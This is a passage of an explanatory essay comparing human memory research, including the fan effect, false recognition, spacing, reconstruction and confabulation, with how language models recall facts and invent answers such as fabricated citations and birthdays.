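In the same study, McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4's recall from its weights by asking for the birthdays of public figures. It got 99% right for the people whose names appear most often online and 23% for those whose names appear least often, although all the birthdays are on Wikipedia. This confirms only the prediction about how frequency affects parametric memory.

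*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents McCoy and colleagues' work as an example of explaining a system by the problem it solves, without describing the mechanism. Their explanation leaves out post-training because they expected next-token prediction, which takes up far more of the training, to have more influence.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested that expectation in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* by repeating some of the tasks with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. How common the task was had less effect. For example, o1 was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or second letters of words, though it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. Accuracy did differ between common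 and rare versions of harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with the letter i.

Later results suggest the same conclusion but are less systematic. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message but failed to encode one, even though its intermediate steps were right. While decoding, it repeatedly expressed doubt about its answer because the text made no sense in English. These observations seem to come from single queries. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that better instructions improved decoding most for uncommon shifts, as we would expect if models have learned those ciphers less well.

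These models are all old now, and a model that can run code can avoid the problem with a few lines of Python. The effect on factual recall is harder to avoid, because no program can calculate someone's birthday from their name.

### No calendar in the weights

Recency is hard to compare between people and models. A person's memory for a fact fades over days, and so does the chance of needing the fact. A model's weights change only during training, so between training runs it can retain a fact for a year without any loss. The closest equivalent to a memory's age is the number of training updates since the fact last appeared in training. Those updates can make a model forget a great deal, as Zucchet and colleagues found when they trained one on facts about new people.

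Forgetting of this kind doesn't depend on how likely a fact is to be needed. If developers shuffle the training text, as they usually do, a document's position doesn't predict how soon its facts will come up again, so an ideal predictor would not favour what it saw last. After training ends, the need for a fact can change while the weights stay the same, as when a country elects a new president.

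A model could show a recency effect without tracking time. Press and colleagues compared Anderson and Schooler's 1991 formula with programs that manage a computer's cache, a small, fast store that has to discard one item whenever it takes in another. They ran headlines from the *New York Times* through a cache of 128 words. One program always discarded the word with the fewest past uses, regardless of dates. Words that had appeared recently were still more likely to be in its cache, and the relationship followed a power curve, probably because frequent words have usually also appeared recently.

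Every realistic program tested showed both practice and recency effects, so practice and recency curves are weak evidence about the mechanism that produced them. Only Anderson and Schooler's formula produced a spacing effect, so spacing is a better test of whether a system works like human memory.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) simulated the spacing effect by storing items as vectors and adding more noise to older ones. Items with widely spaced repetitions were retained 99% of the time, compared with 23% for items repeated all at once. But the widely spaced items also had the most recent last repetition, as the paper acknowledges, whereas Glenberg compared different gaps at the same delay after the second study session. The simulation may therefore show an effect of recency rather than spacing. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) got a similar result with a vector database but the opposite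 result with an attention-based system, where spacing pushed the items out of the context window and recall fell from 100% to zero.

*Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) found that a second list of the same facts in a prompt helped more when other text separated it from the first. There was no obvious reason to expect this, since the benefit of spaced repetition in people seems to depend on how the brain consolidates memories.

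There is little direct evidence about how spacing affects what a model stores in its weights. *When to Review* (2026) borrowed a schedule from flashcard software to decide when a model should see old training examples again, giving priority to those it predicted badly. The model regained older knowledge that it would otherwise have lost to new training. This shows that choosing the right examples to review helps, but not that spacing the reviews does. An experiment to isolate spacing would have to give each fact the same number of repetitions and the same number of updates between the last repetition and the test, and vary only the gaps between repetitions. A human-like model would recall facts better after short gaps if tested early, and after long gaps if tested late.

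### What forgetting costs

The 1989 theory assumes that storage is unlimited and that searching takes a lot of effort. A transformer is closer to the reverse. Its fixed number of weights limits what it can store, and a pass through its layers takes the same amount of computation however many facts the weights hold, so there is no search to stop early.

Press and colleagues' cache also has limited storage, and it incurs a penalty whenever a word it needs is missing. In this setting, Anderson and Schooler's formula did only slightly better than discarding words at random, while the program that counted past uses was among the best. A pattern of forgetting that suits people may therefore work poorly in a language model, even though both have to predict what will be needed.

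In pretraining, the loss from forgetting a fact depends on how often the text requires it. A model that has learned nothing about a person's birthday gives the right date a probability of about 1/365, for a loss of $\ln 365 \approx 5.9$ each time the date appears. Over 10,000 appearances, this adds up to about 59,000. Forgetting a dangerous drug interaction that is mentioned once adds only a few points, however much it matters to a patient. Anderson and Milson's rule can account for importance, because $G$ can be larger for memories that matter more.

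Neither theory guarantees that what is recalled is true. The best prediction of a text includes any misconceptions common in it, and a person may often need to recall a false belief too, for instance to follow what other people are talking about.

The theories differ most in what happens when recall fails. When a person stops searching because $pG$ has fallen below $C$, they have recalled nothing and can say so. In McCoy and colleagues' birthday test, GPT-4 wrongly answered 16 November 1960 for one of the less famous people, the Dutch cyclist Jacques Hanegraaf, who was born on 14 December 1960.

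## Interference and false recognition in people and models

GPT-4 may have got Jacques Hanegraaf's birthday wrong partly because it had learned so many other birthdays. Psychologists call this kind of competition between memories interference, and it is strongest when the memories are similar. They usually study it by having people learn a list of words or sentences and testing them later. Recently, researchers have given such lists to language models too.

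Nearly all of these experiments put the list in the prompt, where the model can still read it while answering, whereas a person has to answer after the list is gone. We therefore learn little from them about whether facts in a model's weights interfere with each other. Far fewer experiments train a model on the facts first.

### The doctor in the park

In 1974, John Anderson had people learn sentences that each put a person in a place, such as "The doctor is in the park". Some people and places appeared in one sentence, others in two or three. The participants then read test sentences and had to decide whether they had learned each one. The false sentences paired familiar people and places in new ways, such as "The doctor is in the bank" when participants had learned that the nurse was there.

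The fan of a person or place is the number of learned facts that involve them. The higher the fan, the longer people took to decide whether a sentence about them was true or false. Two theories of this fan effect predict different errors.

In spreading activation, which ACT-R uses, the link between cue $j$ and fact $i$ has the strength

$$S_{ji} = S - \ln(\text{fan}_j),$$

where $S$ is the strength of the strongest possible link. Suppose "doctor" and "park" each get half of a person's attention. If both go from one fact to 20, the activation of "The doctor is in the park" falls by $\ln 20 \approx 3$. True memories become weaker, so people should recognise them more slowly or miss them.

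In global matching theories, people instead compare a test sentence with the whole list at once, and the sentence feels familiar if the total match is high enough. Suppose each identical sentence in the list adds 1 to the total, and each sentence that shares only the person or only the place adds 1/8. If the person and the place both have fan $f$, the total is $1 + 2(f-1)/8$ for a studied sentence and $2f/8$ for a recombination.

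| Fan | Familiarity of a studied sentence | Familiarity of a recombination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 20 | 5.75 | 5 |

At fan 4, a recombination feels as familiar as a studied sentence does at fan 1. Someone who accepts everything above a fixed level of familiarity will accept more recombinations as fan rises, without missing more studied sentences.

### Twenty locations for one object

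Cao and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 over a much wider range of fan values. They gave it 980 facts that placed objects in locations, using nonsense names so that it couldn't draw on its training data for the answers. Each name appeared in 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 or 20 facts. The model then answered 1,960 questions, half about studied pairs and half about new pairings of the same objects and locations. Five runs, each with new names, gave 9,800 answers in total.

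For comparison, they used two older studies of people, by Wickelgren and Corbett in 1977 and by Reder and Ross in 1983.

| | Fan | Studied pairs accepted | Recombinations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 to 20 | 97.0% to 98.8% | 16.9% to 52.5% |
| People, Reder and Ross | 1 to 4 | no consistent decline | 9% to 22% |
| People, Wickelgren and Corbett | 1 to 2 | 98% to 90% | 3% to 7% |

GPT-4.1 rarely missed a studied pair, but at fan 20 it accepted more than half of the false ones. Cao and colleagues also measured the log-odds of "old" against "new". For recombinations, the average rose from about −4.7 at fan 1 to 0 (even odds) at fan 20. For studied pairs, it rose from about 6.6 to 8.3, whereas spreading activation predicts a fall. The results therefore favour global matching, although the paper's introduction describes them as close to ACT-R.

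The simple sum in the example doesn't fit perfectly either, because it would raise both averages by the same amount. Cao and colleagues plan to fit both theories to the individual answers.

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar asymmetry in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, using Anderson's design with a maximum fan of 3 (each person or place appeared in at most three studied pairs). In the models Mistral and SOLAR, a higher fan for the person lowered confidence that an absent pair was absent. A higher fan for the place also lowered this confidence in Mistral but raised it in SOLAR. Fan had no significant effect on answers about studied pairs in either model.

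Global matching also resembles attention, which compares a question with every earlier position and combines what it finds. A name that occurs in 20 facts provides 20 partial matches, much as overlapping keys add unwanted values when a model looks up a fact in its weights. But Cao and colleagues measured only the model's output, so this explanation of the mechanism remains a guess.

The data don't settle the matter for people. Wickelgren and Corbett's participants missed more studied pairs at fan 2, as spreading activation predicts. The fan effect in people is also largely one of speed. In a 2012 experiment by Schneider and Anderson, a higher fan slowed recognition but left final accuracy unchanged. A model's one-word answer has no comparable delay.

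The length of the test complicates the result for GPT-4.1. Each run was a single conversation, so every question came after a longer text than the one before. From the first seventh of the test to the last, false alarms rose from 12.7% to 64.9% and hits from 95.5% to 99.0%, the same pattern that fan produced. Cao and colleagues mixed the fan levels at random, so high-fan questions didn't come later than others. However, the questions also mention the names. An object with fan 20 appears in 20 facts and 40 questions, while an object with fan 1 appears in one fact and two questions. Some of the familiarity of high-fan names may therefore come from the test. Asking each question in a new conversation, straight after the study list, would remove this problem.

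The effect also depends on the experimental set-up, not only on fan. In a shorter experiment with 32 person-location pairs, raising the fan from 1 to 2 lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 99.1% to 91.5%. In the long experiment, accuracy hardly differed between these two levels.

### The missing word "sleep"

People also falsely recognise words that are related in meaning to words they have studied. James Deese devised the standard test in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in 1995, so psychologists call it the DRM test. Participants study words such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream". The list leaves out "sleep", the word that all the others suggest, but many participants later report that it was there. One explanation is that the studied words activate "sleep" in memory. Another is that people remember the gist of the list better than its exact words.

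Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 eight such lists of 15 words each. It recognised every studied word it was tested on, even after solving maths problems between study and test. It also wrongly recognised 11.4% of the missing words, compared with 5.3% of other unseen words. Cao and colleagues call this "highly consistent" with the effect in people.

That overstates the likeness between models and people. Each test had eight missing words, so the difference between the two rates is about half a word. The two open-weight models in the same study, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, rejected every missing word. People accept far more of these words, 55% or 70% in the studies that researchers use for comparison with models.

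de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, ran the test on six open models with 30 variations of the prompt. Gemma 2 9B accepted 20.2% of the missing words and Llama 3.1 8B accepted 6.8%, and neither accepted any unrelated words. So some small models do show the effect, but the larger versions accepted only 0% and 1.1%. Qwen2 7B accepted about a third of all unseen words, related or not, which is poor recognition in general and not a DRM effect.

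A much simpler system comes closer to the human rate. *The Geometry of Forgetting* used an embedding model, a program that turns each word into a vector so that words with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system counted a word as "old" if it was similar enough to the studied words, with the threshold set just high enough to reject all unrelated words. It accepted 58.3% of the missing words. The close match with the human 55% depends on that threshold, but the system also accepted missing words much more often than unrelated ones at many other thresholds.

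*The Price of Meaning*, by the same group, gives a short proof of why this happens. Suppose the vector for "sleep" is a weighted average of the vectors for the studied words, and the system calculates scores linearly. The score for "sleep" is then the same weighted average of their scores. If three equally weighted studied words score 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90, "sleep" scores 0.88. Any threshold low enough to accept all three also accepts "sleep". Real vectors only come close to such an average, so the proof allows a small error.

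The same paper also tested the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The model accepted none of the missing words, even though their internal vectors were just as hard to separate from those of the studied words. The researchers think it avoids the error by checking the list. When the list is in the prompt, the model can use attention to search for the exact word "sleep", which neither a person nor the embedding system can do. A model that had learned the lists in training couldn't do this either, but none of these studies trained a model on them. The DRM results therefore support the claimed parallel only weakly for memory in the prompt and don't test it for memory in the weights.

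### After "cat" comes "table"

Attention most closely resembles human memory in the order of recall. In a free recall test, people study a list of words and repeat them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was near it on the list, more often one that came after it than one that came before.

The contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR, explains this by a mental context that changes slowly as each word comes in:

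$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{IN}}.$$

Here $t_i$ is the context vector after word $i$, $t_i^{\text{IN}}$ is what the word adds, $\beta$ sets how fast the context changes, and $\rho$ keeps the context vector's length at 1. Take the list "light", "cat", "table", "water", with $\beta = 0.7$, and suppose each word adds only itself. After "table", the context contains "table" with a weight of 0.7, "cat" with 0.5 and "light" with 0.36.

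CMR links each word to the context just before it, so "water" has a strong link to "table". When someone recalls "table", the word re-enters the context and cues the words that followed it, especially "water". Recalling "table" can also bring back the older context in which it appeared, which helps the person recall the words on both sides of it.

Some attention heads in transformers, called induction heads, do something similar. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. If the prompt contains the list above and "cat" appears again later, an induction head makes "table" more likely to come next.

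In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) showed models a random sequence of tokens twice and measured where induction heads attended during the second showing. A perfect induction head would attend only to the token that followed the current one in the first showing. The models' heads also attended to that token's neighbours, and more to later tokens than earlier ones, as in human recall. Across 12 models, CMR fit the 20 strongest induction heads with an average error of 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable values. The best-fitting values of $\beta$ were in the range found for people.

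When Ji-An and colleagues disabled the 10% of heads that most resembled CMR, most models became worse at using earlier text than when they disabled random heads. The researchers acknowledge that these heads may matter for reasons unrelated to their likeness to human memory. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) tested the recall pattern itself. Disabling the induction heads, about 5% of all heads, removed the models' preference for tokens that had been close together in the prompt.

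Salvatore and Zhang (2025), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory*, found a closer match in an older type of translation program, which reads a sentence word by word and updates a single internal state. Attention lets the program return to its earlier states, much as recalling a word in CMR brings back the word's original context. Salvatore and Zhang take the resemblance between programs developed to translate well and a model developed to fit human data as a sign that this use of context is an efficient way to search memory.

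Transformers, which have since replaced those programs, lack such a state and process all positions of a prompt in parallel, so a similar pattern of attention may come from a different mechanism. Ji-An and colleagues leave open whether CMR explains how large transformers work. Induction heads retrieve what is in the prompt, so their nearest equivalent in people is episodic memory, such as remembering a list from this morning, rather than factual knowledge, such as knowing that Paris is the capital of France.

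### Twenty digits without a mistake

In most other list experiments, models remember too well for a useful comparison. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tests ranging from repeating digits to finding routes on a memorised map. The models were nearly perfect on all ten. They repeated sequences of 20 digits without a mistake, while people averaged 6.88 digits.

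Wang and colleagues tried to make models forget so that the models could stand in for students. Telling a model to imitate a person with a limited memory rarely helped. Letting the model write four short notes about the material and answer only from those notes worked better, but its errors still differed from human ones. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for models told to imitate a limited memory and 94% for models that used notes.

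People recall the first and last words of a list better than those in the middle. Cao and colleagues found no such effect in GPT-4.1, but it recognised every word in the 12-word lists, so its scores could not have shown one. The effect is usually weaker in people too when they only have to recognise the words.

Cao and colleagues found that the model's accuracy fell as the study list grew from 32 to 40 pairs, and they count this as a match with people. But they also note that well-controlled studies of human recognition find little or no effect of list length. The decline matches human memory only if we compare the model's recognition with people's recall.

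Models make many mistakes when a prompt contains conflicting versions of a fact. Suppose a prompt says that Alice lives in New York and later that she has moved to Boston. In proactive interference, the old city gets in the way of recalling the new one, and in retroactive interference the opposite happens. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that proactive interference impaired recall more than retroactive interference in all 39 models tested, whereas people learning pairs of items usually show the reverse. More than 97% of the models' wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty.

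Longer prompts alone don't explain such errors. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that the limit on a model's resistance to proactive interference doesn't depend on how much text the model can take in. Telling the model to forget the old information hardly helped. In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, repeating "Humpty Dumpty" between a list of facts and a question about it slowly lowered accuracy, and interfering information lowered it much more. Interference also seems to be the main cause of forgetting in people.

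### From lists to weights

Roberts and colleagues tried to connect the fan effect with what models learn in pretraining. They gave six models lists containing about half of the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether a particular bird was on the list. When a bird was not on the list, Mistral and SOLAR were less sure of its absence if it was typical, such as a robin. The other four models showed no significant effect. The researchers excluded low-probability answers, using cut-offs they chose after looking at the data.

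What the models learned about typical birds is stored in their weights, but the list was in the prompt. How typical a robin is of birds also differs from how many facts a model has learned about robins. The experiment suggests that stored knowledge can affect recognition of a list, but it does not show a fan effect in recall from the weights.

*The Price of Meaning* reports more direct evidence. On PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered every question with fewer than 50 near neighbours, but only 11.3% of those with more than 1,000. Interference is only one possible explanation for the drop. PopQA's questions come from 16 templates, so a question's number of neighbours may depend mainly on its template, and answers to some kinds of question are easier to guess.

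A simple fan effect in the weights would also be hard to reconcile with the effect of frequency. Models know far more facts about Einstein than about an obscure chemist, yet they recall each fact about Einstein more reliably. Global matching avoids this difficulty because it predicts more false alarms for famous names but no loss of true facts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper by three other people, it paired a familiar researcher with a familiar paper, much as the false sentences in Anderson's test paired familiar items. One example isn't enough to establish whether fame makes such errors more common. To find out, researchers would have to vary the number of facts about a person separately from the number of times each fact appears in training.

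*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) tested models' memory for text they had seen only a few times in training. One exposure was usually enough for near-perfect recognition, and three for near-perfect recall. Later training on other text damaged recall much more than recognition, and the loss was fast at first and then slowed, as it does in people.

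*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) shows that learning new facts damages a model's existing knowledge more when the new names resemble real ones. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 10,000 invented places and their countries. In one version, they made the names by joining parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In another, the names were random codes. Learning the realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on facts it had known before by 10.3 percentage points, while learning the random codes lowered it by 2.1. Two sets of partly scrambled names caused losses between these, and the loss was larger for the set whose vectors had overlapped more with those of real places before fine-tuning.

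The number of new facts and the form of training were the same each time, so the difference must come from the names. This is retroactive interference in the weights, and we would expect it from the overlap between stored keys. However, the experiment covered only one relation and a concentrated burst of new facts, unlike the mixed text of pretraining.

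## Filling gaps from general knowledge

People can recall details that come from no particular memory, because they rebuild an event from the little they remember of it and from what usually happens in such situations. Psychologists call this reconstruction.

The best-known demonstration comes from Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist. He had students read a Native American story called "The War of the Ghosts" and write it down from memory after various delays. DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* reprints the original and what one participant wrote after 20 hours. In the original, two young men from Egulac go to the river to hunt seals. Men in a canoe ask them to join a raid, and one of the two refuses because he might be killed and his relatives don't know where he is. In the participant's version, the two men come from Edulac and go fishing, the arrows are in a "boat", and the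 young man refuses "on the ground of family ties".

Other participants made similar changes. According to *Repeated reproduction* (Mercier and Kalampalikis, 2019), people shortened the story, lost its style and altered events so that they seemed more familiar. Bartlett concluded that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction" and hardly ever exact.

Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, think Bartlett overstated his case. He had picked an exotic story partly because he expected it to change, and one woman could still recall two of its proper names about ten years later. Errors do seem to increase over time, although nobody had managed to replicate this before Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* They tested people on the same story after 15 minutes, a week and, where possible, six months. People recalled less each time,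 and a larger share of what they recalled was distorted.

### An office without books

In 1981, William Brewer and James Treyens had people spend a short time in a graduate student's office and then asked what was in it. The office had no books, but 30% of the participants recalled some. Steyvers and Hemmer point out in *Reconstruction from Memory in Naturalistic Environments* (2012) that recalling books would have been correct for almost any other office.

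They therefore tested memory for photographs of ordinary kitchens, offices, dining rooms, hotel rooms and streets. When participants named an object that people expect in such a place, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 18% for unexpected objects. Still, false memories typically occurred when a photograph lacked something expected. For example, 19% of participants recalled a tablecloth in a dining room that had none.

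Steyvers and Hemmer also asked people who had not seen the photographs to list what they would expect to find in each kind of place, then scored the lists as if they were memories of the photographs. The first object was right 85% of the time, and accuracy was still above 55% after 16 objects. Someone who remembers nothing about a particular kitchen can therefore describe it fairly well. The participants who had seen the photographs stopped after about eight to ten objects and were around 90% accurate, which suggests that they left out their weaker guesses.

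### A man of 175 centimetres

In 1991, Janellen Huttenlocher, Larry Hedges and Susan Duncan proposed a mathematical account of such guesses. People in their experiments saw a dot in a circle and later marked where it had been. In this task, people typically divide the circle into quarters and place the dot too close to the middle of its quarter (Sampaio and Wang, 2018). In Huttenlocher and colleagues' account, people combine an inexact memory of the dot with what they know about the category it belongs to.

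Hemmer and Steyvers (2009), in *A Bayesian Account of Reconstructive Memory*, give the formula. Let $\mu_0$ be the category's mean and $\sigma_0^2$ its variance. Let $y$ be the value that a person's memory trace suggests and $\sigma_m^2$ the variance of the noise in that trace. The best estimate is then

$$\hat\mu = w\,\mu_0 + (1-w)\,y, \qquad w = \frac{1/\sigma_0^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + 1/\sigma_m^2}.$$

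One divided by the variance is the precision, so each source counts in proportion to its precision.

Suppose you are trying to recall the height of a man you met last year. Men in his country average 170 cm, with a variance of 100. You remember him as about 190 cm tall, but the memory is vague, with a noise variance of 300. The best estimate weights each height by its precision, which is the inverse of the variance. The precisions are 1/100 and 1/300, so the national average gets three quarters of the weight, and the estimate is $0.75 \times 170 + 0.25 \times 190 = 175$ cm. If you have no usable memory of his height, the memory gets no weight and the estimate is 170 cm.

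This mixture is more accurate on average than either source alone:

| Estimate | Average squared error | Square root, in cm |
|---|---|---|
| Memory trace only | 300 | 17.3 |
| Category mean only | 100 | 10 |
| Weighted average | 75 | 8.7 |

The weighted average is more accurate overall but less accurate for unusual people. For a man whose height differs from the mean by $d$, its expected squared error is $(0.75d)^2 + 0.25^2 \times 300$. This exceeds 300, the expected squared error of memory alone, once $d$ is more than about 22 cm, so memory alone would be more accurate for roughly one man in 40. Zhang's *How And Why Does Schematic Knowledge Affect Memory?* gives the example of someone recalling a visit to a gym that had been converted into a shopping mall, where general knowledge of gyms can only add mistakes.

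The same reasoning explains how people recall things they never saw. A person who has no memory of whether an office contained books can't average "books" and "no books", so they have to choose one. If 95 in 100 offices contain books, the answer "books" is right 95 times and a false memory the other five.

Hemmer and Steyvers tested the theory by having 25 students recall the sizes of pictures of fruit, vegetables and abstract blue shapes. The students overestimated small items and underestimated large ones. Each extra unit of actual size added only about 0.88 units to the recalled size for fruit, 0.81 for vegetables and 0.59 for the shapes. The students also recalled each fruit or vegetable as closer to the usual size for its kind, which they couldn't do for the unfamiliar shapes.

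The result for the shapes conflicted with the formula, under which vague knowledge of a category should have little influence. To fit the data, Hemmer and Steyvers added the assumption that people also store unfamiliar things less precisely. Sampaio and Wang mention another possible explanation for the errors with dots. People may have an unbiased memory of the position but reject any position outside the quarter they remember. This would also move the average answer inwards, without any averaging in the person's head.

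Averaging does explain what happens when people pass a memory on. In another of Bartlett's experiments, one person drew an Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl from memory, the next person reproduced that drawing from memory, and so on until the owl had become a cat. In the height example, if each person learned only the previous person's answer, the expected answers would go from 190 to 175, then to 171.25 and 170.3. After a few more people, they would be almost exactly the category average of 170.

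### No average birthday

A language model that hasn't learned a person's birthday fills the gap in a partly similar way, using what it has learned about birthdays in general to supply a date. When the missing detail is typical, this can work as well for a model as for a person describing a kitchen. For example, a model can say that an obscure novelist from Lyon wrote in French without having read anything about the novelist's books.

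The comparison fails for exact facts, because averaging reduces error only when a close answer is better than a distant one. An estimate of 175 cm is useful for a man who is really 178 cm tall. The average birthday falls around the beginning of July, but for someone born on 5 July, 2 July is no better an answer than 2 December.

Models learn the whole range of likely values and usually pick one at random instead of answering with the average. Suppose a model had the same information about the man's height as you do. Its probabilities would centre on 175 with a variance of 75, and it might answer 168 one time and 181 another. The average squared error of these picks is 150, twice that of always answering 175.

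When a language model invents a citation to a paper, it combines typical parts. The authors may be real people in the field, the journal may publish such work, and the words in the title may often occur together. Models can invent legal citations in the same way, and even a page number that is only slightly wrong makes a citation useless. In 2023, lawyers in New York submitted a court filing that cited "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", which ChatGPT had invented, at volume 925, page 1339 of the Federal Reporter. That page belongs to a different case.

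Linardon and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research Using Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o write six literature reviews about three psychiatric disorders and tried to find each of the 176 works it cited. Thirty-five of them, or 20%, did not exist. The rate was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. Of the references to real works, 45% contained mistakes, such as a wrong identification number.

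We would expect these differences if a model invents more where it has stored less, since far more has been published about depression than about the other two disorders. However, a guessed title is also more likely to match a real paper when the literature is large. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and a chatbot that searches for references has less need to guess.

### Four months married, with four children

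In medicine, confabulation is a symptom in which a patient, usually with a memory disorder, says false things about the past without intending to deceive anyone. Doctors distinguish between provoked confabulation, in which the patient is answering a question about something they can't remember, and spontaneous confabulation, which occurs without a question and can lead the patient to act on a false belief. The neurologist Armin Schnider has described a woman in hospital who insisted she had to feed her baby, although her child was over 30.

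Provoked confabulation, in which a patient gives a false memory in reply to a question, may be ordinary reconstruction from an unusually poor memory. In 1987, Michael Kopelman compared patients' attempts to retell a story with those of healthy people who had heard it a week earlier, and found similar errors. A chatbot's invented birthday is also a reply to a question, so it is closer to provoked confabulation than to the spontaneous kind. An AI agent may act on an invented detail, such as by calling a function that doesn't exist, but it does so while working on a task someone gave it.

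The more severe cases have two main explanations. Morris Moscovitch and others blame a failure to monitor retrieval. On this account, everyone's memory produces some wrong candidates, and healthy people notice that these conflict with other things they know. One of Moscovitch's patients said he had been married for about four months, then said he had four children, the eldest of whom was 32. When Moscovitch asked how this was possible, the man defended his first answer by saying that the children were adopted, even though he had the information he needed to correct it.

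Some models also have information that they fail to use. The signals Nguyen and colleagues found inside ten models identified unanswerable questions better than the models' replies did. But brain damage has impaired a check that the patient could once make, whereas developers may never have trained a model to make one. A familiar name can even suppress a model's refusal. The monitoring account also explains only why a false answer gets through, not where it came from.

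Schnider proposes that these patients confuse past and present. In an experiment published in 1996, he and his colleagues showed patients a series of pictures and asked which ones had already appeared in that series. An hour later they used the same pictures in a second series and told the patients to ignore the first. Patients who confabulated spontaneously wrongly said that many pictures they remembered from the first series had already appeared in the second. Their memories were real, but they couldn't tell which ones applied to the present task.

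A model has no personal past to confuse with the present. The nearest equivalent is an outdated answer, such as the name of a president who has since left office. Training text spans many years, so a model can retrieve a statement that was once true. This can't explain an invented birthday, which was never correct.

### 212 made-up answers

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) compares a model's invented answers with those of a healthy person. Marín had a non-expert answer 212 questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming without looking anything up. A non-expert asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, for example, might say that it repairs badly folded proteins, when it actually cuts DNA. Marín also instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write plausible false answers to the same questions.

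Marín then used four embedding models to measure how similar the answers were. A simple test for false answers was whether the right answer was more similar to the question than the false one was, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For comparison, Marín included false answers that ChatGPT had written for HaluEval, an older test with different questions.

| Who wrote the false answers | Similarity to the right answers | Right answer closer to the question |
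|---|---|---|
| A non-expert | 0.72 to 0.92 | 69% to 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 to 0.96 | 73% to 76% |
| ChatGPT, for HaluEval | 0.10 to 0.78 | 88% to 97% |

The person's inventions and Claude's were about equally hard to detect, although Claude's resembled the right answers more closely. The person's mistakes were easiest to detect when they included terms from a neighbouring field, as in the CRISPR example. In subjects where answers follow a fixed pattern, such as programming, the test succeeded only 57% of the time, compared with 88% for explanations of how things work.

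We can learn little from these results about confabulation in models, because Claude was following an instruction to write something false. A better comparison would use wrong answers that a model gave while trying to answer correctly. The human answers also all came from one person. Marín calls the procedure provoked confabulation, but this person presumably knew when an answer was a guess, whereas a patient who confabulates usually believes the answer.

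### Hallucinations as stories

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argue that invented text can be useful. They say that people make sense of incomplete information by turning it into a story, and that models do something similar. To test this, they trained a classifier to recognise stories and used its score, from 0 to 1, to measure how much a text resembles one. They applied it to three collections of dialogue in which each reply was already labelled as hallucinated or not.

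Replies labelled as hallucinations scored higher on average than truthful ones in all three collections: 0.62 to 0.52 in FaithDial, 0.66 to 0.56 in BEGIN and 0.66 to 0.64 in HaluEval. However, people wrote the replies in FaithDial, and BEGIN mixes human replies with those of old models such as GPT-2. The difference almost disappears in HaluEval, the only collection in which a chatbot wrote all the hallucinations, and even there it was following instructions. The truthful replies in FaithDial also include generic and uncooperative ones, which are unlikely to score highly as stories.

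Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like replies were more coherent. The relationship was statistically significant because they had more than 65,000 replies, but it was tiny, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.004 (0 would mean that one measure doesn't help predict the other). They acknowledge that they haven't shown that storytelling causes coherence or benefits users.

### A word with an explanation inside it

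Some writers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because models don't perceive anything. Sui and colleagues report two other reasons for the preference. "Confabulation" is less likely to stigmatise people with mental illness, and healthy people also confabulate when they reconstruct everyday memories. But Sui and colleagues accept that both words describe software as if it were a person.

The main objection to the word "confabulation" is that it suggests a cause. A reader who knows the medical meaning may assume that a model once had the right memory, that it believes its answer, or that some normal check has broken down. Moscovitch's patient had lived through decades of marriage, but a model may never have read the birthday it gets wrong. Researchers have some evidence of unused internal signals in models, but no evidence that these are left over from a check that once worked. The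 word describes the answers better than it describes their cause, because like those of Bartlett's readers, they are fluent and typical and include details that nobody supplied.

The psychiatrist Robin Emsley proposed in 2023 replacing the term "hallucinations" with "fabrications and falsifications," although scientists already use those terms for two kinds of research misconduct.
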